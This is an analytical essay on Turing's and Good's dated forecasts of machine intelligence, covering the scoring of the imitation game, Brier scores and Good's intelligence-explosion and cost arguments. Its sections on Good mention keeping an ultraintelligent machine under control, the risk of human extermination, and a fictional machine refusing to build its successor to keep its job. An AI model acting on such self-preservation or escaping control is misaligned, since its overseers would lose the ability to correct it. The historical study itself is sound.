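# Turing's and Good's dated forecasts of machine intelligence, and how they turned out

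## Turing, Good and how an old forecast can be checked

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who worked out much of the theory of computation before anyone had built an electronic computer. In 1950 he forecast that in about fifty years a computer would be able to pass for a person with an average questioner at least three times in ten, in five minutes of typed conversation. Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) was an English statistician who had worked under Turing during the Second World War. In a paper he finished in May 1964, he judged it more likely than not that someone would build a machine far surpassing every human intellect before the end of the twentieth century. Only Good lived past the date of his own forecast, by more than eight years.

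Turing's forecast appeared in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper replaces the question "Can machines think?", which Turing considered too vague, with one about a game he called the imitation game. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's writings, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who called the paper "propaganda" meant to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent machines seriously. Gandy remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Good's forecast appears in the conclusions of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long technical paper mostly about memory, meaning and the brain.

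### Two colleagues

Good trained as a pure mathematician and did no graduate work in statistics. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, he became a statistician through his work at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. He arrived in May 1941 and spent two years in Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher. Turing ran the section, and Good picked up from him a practical form of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Good had already read some of the theory, but the working method was Turing's. After the war Good set out the approach in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), and Turing read the first draft. So when Good wrote "more probable than not", he meant specifically a degree of belief above one half.

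In a 1993 interview, published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing at Bletchley. The mathematician Max Newman was a mentor to both men. He had taught Turing at Cambridge, ran the section where Good spent the second half of the war, and recruited Good to Manchester University in 1945. He hired Turing there after Good had left. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a set of notes from a Manchester philosophy seminar that Turing attended in October 1949, records Newman arguing that logic could not settle the question of machine intelligence and that people would have to work on it experimentally.

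All this affects how much their agreement is worth, and Turing's own wartime arithmetic explains why. He measured the weight of a piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H, in units called decibans, as

weight = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(E given H) / P(E given not-H) ].

Weights of evidence can be added when the pieces of evidence are independent. If an expert is ten times as likely to predict intelligent machines when they really are coming as when they are not, the prediction has a weight of 10 decibans. A second such expert who reaches the same view independently brings the total to 20 decibans, a factor of 100, while one who merely repeats the first adds nothing. Good's forecast is somewhere between those cases. He told Banks that his paper was prompted by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and by the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, neither of which came from Turing. But his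 interest in the subject went back to conversations with Turing, so the two men's forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

### What computers could do

The computer Turing knew best in 1950 was in Manchester. By his count, its memory held 174,380 binary digits, or about 22 kilobytes: 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 digits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 each, and about 300 digits elsewhere. (A few lines earlier he rounds the total to 165,000.) He also compared the memory to paper. A hundred sheets, each with 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, would hold about as much as three such machines, so one machine's memory would fit on about 33 sheets.

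Within that space the machine could do anything a clerk with a rule book could do, provided somebody had written out the rules. It added, multiplied, stored results, and jumped to a different instruction if a given position held a zero. Newman had wanted it for pure mathematics, but Good recalled that it became mainly a number cruncher. Although Good's job at Manchester included some thinking about the new machine, he also admitted having wrongly supposed that a single computer could do all the calculations needed in the British Isles.

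In 1950 no program could hold a conversation. Turing himself asked why the experiment shouldn't be tried straight away, since several computers were already running. His short answer was that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available.

Eight years later there was a little more progress to report. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) mentioned programs that played checkers and chess and programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry. He did not think anyone had yet programmed a computer to do much that came close to thinking. He based his hopes on the speed and reliability of electronics. He said that the Perceptron, invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to distinguish shapes in the left half of its sensor grid from shapes in the right half, and was rumoured to be able to tell squares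 from circles. Rosenblatt appeared to have withdrawn his theorems about it.

By the time he wrote his forecast, Good regarded storage as a largely solved problem. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine could already hold that many. Finding the right statement quickly was still a problem, and he thought human memory showed "its near magic" in doing this. He expected a chess program to beat a grandmaster sometimes by springing a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He saw more value in the computer as a player's "rough paper", doing the routine calculation while the human supplied the imagination. The British Atlas was the fastest machine of the period for a few months, until IBM overtook it. Good's next post, at Oxford, was a joint appointment with the laboratory that housed an Atlas.

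### The imitation game

Turing first described his game with three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who can be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

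The three parties are the interrogator and two hidden witnesses (Turing's word), one a machine and one a human being. Later in the paper, Turing gave the human part to a man. Copeland concludes from this and other passages that Turing probably did not mean the machine to impersonate a woman in particular. On his reading, the all-human game supplies the score that the machine has to match.

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. A machine playing the game well has reason to do arithmetic slowly and make mistakes, since speed and accuracy would expose it at once. Witnesses may also brag about their looks or strength, because the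 interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the imitation game because its conversation was unlike a person's. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine turned out to play well. Failure in the game is therefore poor evidence that a machine cannot think, whether or not success is good evidence that it can.

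Many later tests dropped one of the witnesses. In these two-party tests, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human or machine. This is easier to organise, but it removes the comparison available in the three-party game, where the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and can compare their answers question by question. With a single witness, the interrogator has to rely on their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a generous interrogator can call every witness human.

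### Counting the verdicts

Turing proposed using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on "how often the right identification was given". He forecast that this correct-identification rate would be no more than 70 per cent after five minutes of questioning. Recent experimenters tend to quote the win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Each error in these games is a win for the machine, so the two rates add up to 100 per cent.

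If interrogators pick the machine as the human in 60 of 200 three-party games, the machine's win rate is 30 per cent and the correct-identification rate is 70 per cent, which is just within Turing's limit. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win about 100 games, because interrogators would be guessing. If a machine won 120, interrogators would be right only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. That can happen when a machine fits people's idea of a human better than the human witnesses do.

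Two-party results do not convert so simply, because a machine's pass rate means little unless we also know how often the same interrogators judged real people to be human. Suppose one panel of interrogators talks to 100 people and 100 machines, one at a time, and judges 70 of the people and 30 of the machines to be human. It is right about 70 people and 70 machines, or 70 per cent of the total. A more trusting panel judges 90 of the people and 50 of the machines to be human. It is right about 90 people and 50 machines, which is again 70 per cent. The machines' pass rate is 30 per cent with the first panel and 50 per cent with the second, even though both panels are equally good at telling machines from people.

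A small number of games can also mislead. A machine that wins only one three-party game in ten over the long run will still, by luck, win three or more in a contest of ten about 7 per cent of the time, and its makers can then announce that it has reached Turing's figure of 30 per cent. Over thirty games, the chance of an equally good result (nine wins or more) falls to about 0.2 per cent. A test also needs a fair number of interrogators, because Turing's forecast was about an "average interrogator".

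### Event, date and probability

A checkable forecast needs an event that an outsider could recognise, a date by which it should happen, and a statement of how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Forecasts often lack one of these. In the same IBM lecture, Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it came within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on". Counting from the end of 1958, that gives a range from 1972 to 1988. The forecast is hard to check because "really useful" is vague and Good gave odds only for the hundred years, not for the range.

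Turing's and Good's forecasts do better, in different ways. Turing predicted an event that an experimenter can measure, but he expressed his confidence in it only as "I believe". The 70 per cent in his sentence is the score that he predicted interrogators would not exceed, though it is easily misread as his odds of being right. Good did state a probability, though only as a lower bound. His event is much harder to recognise, since it requires a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities.

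Once a forecast's date has passed, we can check whether it came true on time, whether it came true late, and whether the reason given for it was right. These answers can differ. Suppose an engineer promises that a bridge will open by June because the steel is due in March. The steel never arrives, the builders switch to concrete, and the bridge opens in October. The promise was false by its date but came true late, and the reason behind it was wrong. The reason would still have been wrong if the concrete had set quickly and the bridge had opened in May.

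The verdict on the date matters to anyone who planned around June, and giving the forecaster full credit for an event in October ignores that it was late. The verdict on whether the event happened at all matters to people who argued over whether it was possible. Turing spent nearly half of his paper on objections, some of which held that no machine could ever think. A machine that plays his game well in some later year counts against those objections as much as one that did so in 2000 would have. The verdict on the reasons helps a reader judge the next forecast, because a date that was right by accident is no reason to trust the method that produced it.

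For the first verdict there is a standard measure whenever the forecaster has given a number. The Brier score takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, the year of Turing's paper. For a single forecast it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability stated beforehand and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever the weather. The squaring has a purpose: a forecaster who privately believes q but announces p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q, so shading one's opinion does not pay.

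"More probable than not" means only that p is above 0.5. If the event happens by its date, the score is below 0.25; if it does not, the score is between 0.25 and 1. The formula cannot score Good more precisely than this, and it cannot score Turing at all because he attached no number to his belief. A single score would also show little about either man's judgement. An 80 per cent forecast should fail one time in five, so it takes a run of forecasts to tell an unlucky forecaster from a poor one.

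## What Turing predicted in 1950, clause by clause

Turing made two forecasts in a single paragraph of his 1950 paper, where he stated his own beliefs before taking up the objections to machine thought. The first was that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to get a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to do well at the imitation game. He expected that, once five minutes of questions were over, "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly. Almost every phrase in this forecast leaves some room for interpretation, though it looks precise.

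The date is the most definite part of the prediction. *Mind* published the paper in October 1950, so fifty years later was 2000, and Turing twice wrote of "the end of the century" elsewhere in the paper. The word "about" could allow for 1995 or 2005, but hardly for the 2020s.

Turing expected that such a program would be possible by 2000, which is a weaker claim than that somebody would have written it. If no program in 2000 could do it, a defender could still say that a better programmer might have succeeded on the same computers. Turing did not leave himself that defence, because he wrote later in the paper that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

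The forecast gives the storage figure without a unit, but Turing had defined storage capacity a few pages earlier as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so the unit is the binary digit. That makes 10⁹ about 125 megabytes, nearly 6,000 times what the Manchester machine held. Turing was forecasting how much storage would be enough to play the game, which is a much bolder claim than forecasting how much memory computers would have. Later writers have often treated the figure as a separate prediction about hardware and given him credit for it, because ordinary personal computers had roughly that much memory by 2000. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) calls it impressively accurate, and the database researcher Jim Gray uses much the same words in his prize lecture *What Next?* (1999). It is unclear whether Turing meant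 10⁹ as a limit. If he did, a program that plays just as well but needs a thousand times the storage fulfils only part of the forecast.

Turing did not say what he meant by an "average interrogator". It could be a typical adult or the mean result of a panel. In a 1952 radio discussion he said that the judges should not be experts about machines, and in a 1948 report, where the game was chess, he wanted a rather poor player as the judge. Copeland uses these remarks against an objection by the psychologist Robert French. People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one ("fish" helps with "chips"), and French argued that an interrogator could unmask any machine by measuring this effect in both witnesses. Copeland replies that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds, and that the rules allow questions but no laboratory equipment.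 Neither Turing nor Copeland settles how much practice an average interrogator has had. People who have chatted with computers for years know what to look for, which nobody did in 1950.

The 70 per cent is easier to picture with a little algebra. Suppose an interrogator really does see through the machine in a fraction k of the games and tosses a coin in the rest. The correct-identification rate is then

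k + (1 − k)/2,

which equals 0.7 when k is 0.4. So Turing's forecast leaves room for interrogators to catch the machine outright in two games out of five.

Turing did not say whether the two witnesses share the five minutes of questioning or get five minutes each, or whether time spent waiting for an answer counts. The pauses in his sample dialogue add up to forty-five seconds. At forty words a minute, five minutes of continuous typing produces 200 words, including both questions and answers. He gave no time limit when he first described the game.

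### A forecast taken for a pass mark

Turing's 70 per cent figure is his forecast of how well machines would be doing by about 2000. The standard for passing is separate and depends on how people do, because interrogators must "decide wrongly as often" with a machine as they do in the man-woman game.

To apply that standard, an experimenter would first run the man-woman game and count the interrogators' errors. If they are wrong in 45 per cent of those games, a machine must cause errors in at least 45 per cent of its own games to pass the test. A machine that manages only 30 per cent fails the test, even though it fulfils the forecast. If interrogators are wrong in only 20 per cent of the man-woman games, a machine that reaches 25 per cent passes the test but falls short of the forecast. The two standards are the same only if the interrogators' error rate in the man-woman game is 30 per cent,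 and Turing gave no figure for that rate.

Unlike Copeland, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thinks the man-woman game is a distraction. In The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, he points out that a man who wins it has not shown that he is a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that a good enough imitation of intelligence is as good as the real thing. If Hodges is right, there is no human score to match, and the natural standard is a correct-identification rate of 50 per cent, meaning the interrogator cannot tell the witnesses apart. Neither Hodges's reading nor Copeland's gives a pass mark of 70 per cent.

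Gray's lecture turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. He told his audience that a computer passes the Turing test if it fools the judge 30 per cent of the time, and he made this one of a dozen long-range research goals. He then quoted Turing's sentence, which does not mention passing or failing. Gray also remarked that in the man-woman game the judge seems in practice to be right about 70 per cent of the time. If so, judges are wrong about 30 per cent of the time when both players are human, which would justify his pass mark, but he named no source for the remark.

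The number in Turing's forecast became useful when people began staging the test as a contest, because an organiser who wants to announce a winner needs a threshold, and Turing's paper gives no other score for a machine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the idea of staging the test to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum described people's conversations with his program ELIZA as a striking form of it. Public tests began in the early 1990s and came to dominate how people understood Turing's proposal. The organisers of a 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London relied on Turing's number, and BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes that event as the first time a machine passed the test.

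The pass-mark reading is convenient, and Turing's wording also supports it. He introduced the forecast as his belief about "the more accurate form of the question", which was whether a computer could play the game satisfactorily. A score that he thought unsatisfactory would have been an odd answer. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) also describes him as predicting that a machine would pass by the end of the century.

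On the other side, *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) takes the test to be the question of whether imaginable computers would do well in the game, and treats the fifty-year forecast as a personal opinion that Turing confessed to holding. This reading fits the text better, because the 70 per cent and the five minutes appear together in the forecast and are not part of his account of the rules. When he explained the test on the radio in 1952, he required only that a "considerable proportion" of a jury be fooled.

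Some scholars go further and deny that Turing proposed a practical experiment at all. *Passed the Turing Test* argues that he was using the game as a thought experiment, because he kept changing the conditions, with a woman, a man or another machine as the second witness. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) sets out the successive versions of his question, including the forecast. This reading fits most of Turing's paper, but the forecast is still a prediction, because he gave it a date and a score and proposed to wait to see whether it came true.

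People have also overstated the prediction. Copeland found two academic books from the 1990s that reverse it, with computers deceiving the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. He also complains that people often quote Turing as promising artificial intelligence indistinguishable from the human kind by the turn of the century. The machines Turing predicted would be distinguishable, since interrogators would identify them correctly in seven games out of ten.

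### The forecast about words

In his second forecast, two sentences later, Turing wrote that he believed the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much by the end of the century that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He had just dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss, so he was predicting that people would stop objecting to the phrase, not that anyone would answer the question.

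This forecast can come true without the first, and the first without it. People might get used to saying that a slow computer is "thinking", which would change usage but not opinion. Or machines might regularly fool interrogators while educated people still deny that machines think. Turing named both usage and opinion, so he seems to have meant more than a figure of speech. He didn't say how many people must agree or who counts as educated. A poll is an obvious way to check this forecast, though at the start of the paper he had called it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by a Gallup poll.

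Turing also defended publishing such predictions. He wrote that the popular picture of scientists moving steadily from one established fact to the next was quite mistaken. He argued that conjectures are useful because they suggest lines of research, and that they do no harm if readers can tell them from proved facts.

### Where the numbers came from

In the paper's last section, Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and said that if he had, he would not have spent so long on his opponents' errors. He offered a set of estimates instead.

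Published estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and Turing favoured the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking and that most of the rest held visual impressions. A typed conversation needs few of those, so he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man", meaning a human witness who also lacks a store of visual impressions. His figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of the highest. It is also half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 2 × 10⁹.

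Turing was not very worried about the engineering. A store of 10⁷ bits was practicable with the methods of 1950, so capacity had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than real ones.

The hard part was to write the program. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. To fill 10⁹ digits at that rate takes a million working days, or more than 2,700 years for one person. He concluded that about sixty workers might do it:

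1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

The estimate leaves little margin. Sixty people would have to work 333 days a year for 50 years, and, as Turing put it, nothing could go into the wastepaper basket.

In this calculation, Turing took the 10⁹ digits and the fifty years as given and solved for the number of workers, so it is not where the date came from. With 120 people the same arithmetic gives 25 years, and with 30 it gives a century. Nothing else in the paper gives the date either. He based the storage figure loosely on the brain, and he seems to have judged that fifty years would be long enough.

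Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method" than programming by hand "seems desirable", and proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He described an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The programmers would then have to write only a small part of the 10⁹ digits, and teaching would fill in most of the rest. As a first approximation, he assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

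Turing expected to need more than one attempt to find a good child machine. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution works through mutation and natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will help.

Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards, which would make the behaviour just before them more likely to recur, and punishments, which would make it less likely. Because these carry very little information, the machine would also need instruction in some language. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine. A machine taught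 this way would make humanlike mistakes without special coaching, which Turing considered an advantage in the imitation game.

Turing had already tried to teach a learning machine a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He did not know whether it was better to start with something abstract like chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he recommended trying both.

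### Two broadcasts

Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio. His talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* was broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. No recordings of his broadcasts survive, so the scripts are the evidence for what he said. Copeland printed the 1951 talk from the typescript, with Turing's handwritten corrections.

In it Turing said it was "probable" that by the end of the century a machine could be programmed to answer questions so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. He had in mind something like an oral examination, but with everything typed. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was plenty of room for others.

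The date is the same as in 1950, but the standard is, if anything, more ambitious, since an interrogator who is right seven times in ten is not finding the task extremely difficult. He said that imitating a brain would probably take at least a hundred times the storage capacity of the Manchester computer. He later put that machine's capacity at half a million digits, which would make the minimum about 5 × 10⁷, below the 10⁹ that he would have been surprised to see exceeded. He still saw programming as the greater obstacle, and compared it to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. He was much vaguer about machines that might think more intelligently than people. He said that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

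The other broadcast was a discussion with Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and transmitted it on 14 and 23 January. Turing described a version of the test in which a jury questions one witness at a time, usually a machine but sometimes a man, so that jurors cannot just answer "machine" every time. Newman suggested that this would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

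The wording of the hundred-year answer is reasonably secure. Two copies of an undated script, the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/6*, survive at King's College, Cambridge. Copeland printed the exchange from a script there that carries a note that nobody had checked it against the version as broadcast. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that the speakers revised their parts before the programme and that Turing made the most changes. She appears to have used the final script, which the BBC's archives hold, because she quotes Turing's remark about analogies that "ring the bell" in the brain, a phrase missing from Copeland's text. Her wording of the hundred-year answer matches Copeland's. The speakers were reading from prepared scripts, so the answer was probably not a slip of the tongue.

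| | 1950 paper | 1951 talk | 1952 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | about 2000 | end of the century | 2052 or later |
| Confidence | "I believe" | "probable" | "I should say" |
| Time for questions | five minutes | no limit stated | no limit stated |
| Who judges | an average interrogator | not stated | a jury without machine experts |
| Result | at most 70 per cent right | "extremely difficult to guess" | the machine can "stand any chance" |

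Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. Copeland is more cautious and says that the 1952 prediction seems to concern a more substantial success. He restates it as a forecast that no computer before 2052 will match the error rate of the man-woman game with no questions barred. That is a reasonable guess at what Turing meant, but the comparison with the man-woman game comes from the 1950 paper, and neither Newman nor Turing mentioned it in this exchange.

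The phrase "no questions barred" cannot by itself explain why Turing's 1952 forecast was so much later than his 1950 one, because the 1950 game also let the interrogator ask about anything. The five-minute limit in the 1950 forecast can explain more of the difference, since a program might survive five minutes of small talk and fail in the second hour. Newman was also offering to write questions himself, and as a mathematician who had worked closely with the Manchester machine, he was not an average interrogator. These two changes make the 1952 test much harder, so Turing could consistently expect a machine to pass the 1950 test by 2000 and the 1952 test no earlier than 2052.

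The 1951 talk is harder to reconcile with Turing's 1952 answer, because it names the end of the century without the five-minute limit or the 70 per cent. Proudfoot's article covers both broadcasts but leaves out the 1951 forecast, which counts against her reading. The two broadcasts might be consistent if an oral examination keeps to a subject the candidate has prepared, while Newman could ask about anything. Or Turing may have grown more cautious in the eight months between them. The scripts are not enough to settle which explanation is right. Either way, his 1952 answer does not withdraw the 1950 forecast, which has its own date, score and time limit. It adds a second forecast that can fail in the opposite direction, since "at least 100 years" is wrong if a machine holds its own under unrestricted questioning before 2052.

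## What Good predicted, and the argument behind it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine before the twentieth century was over and that this would be the last invention people ever needed, because the machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". He said these conclusions were mainly his own opinions, which he thought was unavoidable in a paper on the subject at that time.

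The definition sets a very high bar. The words "any man however clever" make the best person in each field the standard, and "all" allows no exceptions. A machine that outdid every mathematician and every chess player but wrote mediocre poetry would not meet it. Good did not propose a test or a judge, and seeming human is irrelevant to his definition. A program that chats like an average person for five minutes would fall far short of it.

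His forecast joins two claims and gives the pair a probability above one half. The probability of the pair is

P(built by 2000) × P(last invention, given that it is built),

so each factor must be above one half, and building the machine must be at least as likely as the pair. Good seems to have thought that the second claim followed almost automatically from the first. But where he first called the machine the last invention, he added a condition: it had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He left this condition out of his conclusions. If we put it back and suppose that a machine would be docile with probability 0.7, the chance of building one by 2000 has to be above 0.71 for the forecast to hold together. Good gave neither number.

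Good made the forecast before 1965, the year usually cited for it. He based the paper on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. A declassified US National Security Agency bibliography, reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2011), lists what looks like an early version, dated May 1963, with a title about memory, meaning and the "economical construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper on pages 31 to 88 of *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965), and a later Virginia Tech reprint also has a 1965 copyright date, but the publisher dates *Advances in Computers* (1966) to 1 January 1966. The forecast's deadline is the end of 2000, so Good was looking about thirty-seven years ahead.

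### From one machine to an explosion

Good's argument for the explosion takes only a few lines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities would also surpass everyone at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. People would then have no need to invent anything, because the machines would do it better.

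The first steps of Good's argument follow almost from his definition. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. But the definition compares the machine only with individuals. Thousands of people working over decades might design the first such machine, and it could be better than each of them without being better than all of them together. A defender of Good could reply that people would build many copies, or that the machines would work much faster than human designers. Either reply needs facts about cost and speed that the definition does not contain.

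Good's next step, from a better machine to an explosion, is less certain than his word "unquestionably" implies. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more able than the one before. After fifty generations, the machines are about 117 times as able as the first. If instead improvements get harder to find, the first redesign might add 50 per cent, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but ability never rises above about 2.4 times its starting level. Good gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones. He also didn't say how long each generation would take, and if generations were slow, the process would not be an explosion.

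Good considered one objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

The idea that self-improvement starts only above a threshold predates Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing about the dangers of intelligent machines, quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann argued that machines below a critical level of complexity would produce only simpler machines, while those above it could produce machines more complex than themselves, and the process could become explosive.

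Good also wrote of a critical size and an "explosion" in his December 1958 lecture at IBM. He thought that once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it could start designing a better one. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology and no longer have to work. Whether this ended in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many superb ones. He therefore valued the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would give people longer to adapt.

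This argument describes what would happen once somebody had built the first ultraintelligent machine, and its strength does not depend on when that happens. It supports Good's claim about the last invention, but his claim about the twentieth century needs separate support.

### Twice the price of a person

Some of that support comes from Good's reply to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost.

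If this claim is right, anyone who can afford a machine of ordinary human ability would need only twice the budget for one that surpasses everybody, so a forecast of human-level machines is nearly a forecast of ultraintelligent ones.

Good offered no calculation for the factor of two, but he had used similar reasoning before. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an earlier text, apparently his 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence, in which he started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would get them to the baby Newton and beyond. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical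 one.

Good thus raised his estimate of the cost of the last stage from a few per cent extra to double. Either figure makes sense if differences in ability among people come from small differences in their brains. They may, since a genius's brain is not much bigger than anyone else's, but it is less clear that the same holds beyond the human range. Whales, by one published estimate, have about three times as many neurons as people, and Good wrote, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, extra neurons alone don't produce ultraintelligence, and a doubled budget would also have to cover a better design.

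### The megakeynes

Because the first ultraintelligent machine would be expensive, Good asked what it would be worth. He invented a unit, the keynes, equal to £10¹¹, citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least that much to the world. Good had opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He suggested that the machine might be worth a megakeynes, or £10¹⁷, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anybody would put up more than about a millikeynes, or £10⁸, and joked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

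If p is the chance that spending a millikeynes will produce the machine, the project breaks even when

p × £10¹⁷ = £10⁸, so p = 10⁻⁹.

A one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to break even. Good gave his own figure for a chance that would justify the expense, but the online transcription of the paper gives it as "108", with a note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the exponent must be negative, and he presumably wrote 10⁻⁸, ten times the break-even chance.

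Good took such small probabilities seriously on principle. James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of advanced AI, says in Gizmodo that Good gave God's existence a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind.

The calculation leaves out Good's passing remark that the sign of the machine's value is uncertain, by which he meant that it might make the human race redundant instead of saving it. Suppose that a machine, once built, turns out well with probability q, and that a bad outcome would be as harmful as a good one would be valuable. The expected value of success is then (2q − 1) megakeynes. When q is 0.75, this is half a megakeynes, and the break-even chance only doubles, to two in a billion. When q is 0.5, the expected value is zero, and no chance of success could justify any spending. When q is below 0.5, a higher chance of success makes the project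 a worse investment. With stakes this large, the case for spending depends much more on q than on p, and Good did not estimate q.

The calculation cannot support the forecast either, since a project can be well worth its cost with only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The money Good thought available also fell far short of his own estimate for simulating every neuron in a human brain, which was about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. A millikeynes was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, or less than three cents per neuron. Engineers would have to make artificial neurons some 360 times cheaper or manage with far fewer of them. Good did not say which he expected, though in his 1958 lecture he had predicted that very small and inexpensive units would exist within about ten years.

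### What the machine would be like

Good described only the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would create the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He gave no blueprint and expected nobody to start drawing one until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". But he did make predictions about the first machine and the developments that would lead to it, and he was much surer of some than of others.

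| What Good expected | By when | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Large computers running at a billion pulses per second | about 1980 | "surely" |
| People and computers working so closely that their feats attract large grants | about 1980 | "likely" |
| A machine with a huge number of parts working in parallel | no separate date | "fairly probable", then "will need to be" |
| A very large artificial neural net | no separate date | "likely" |
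| Training partly by reward and punishment | no separate date | "will be" |
| High linguistic ability | no separate date | "will have" |
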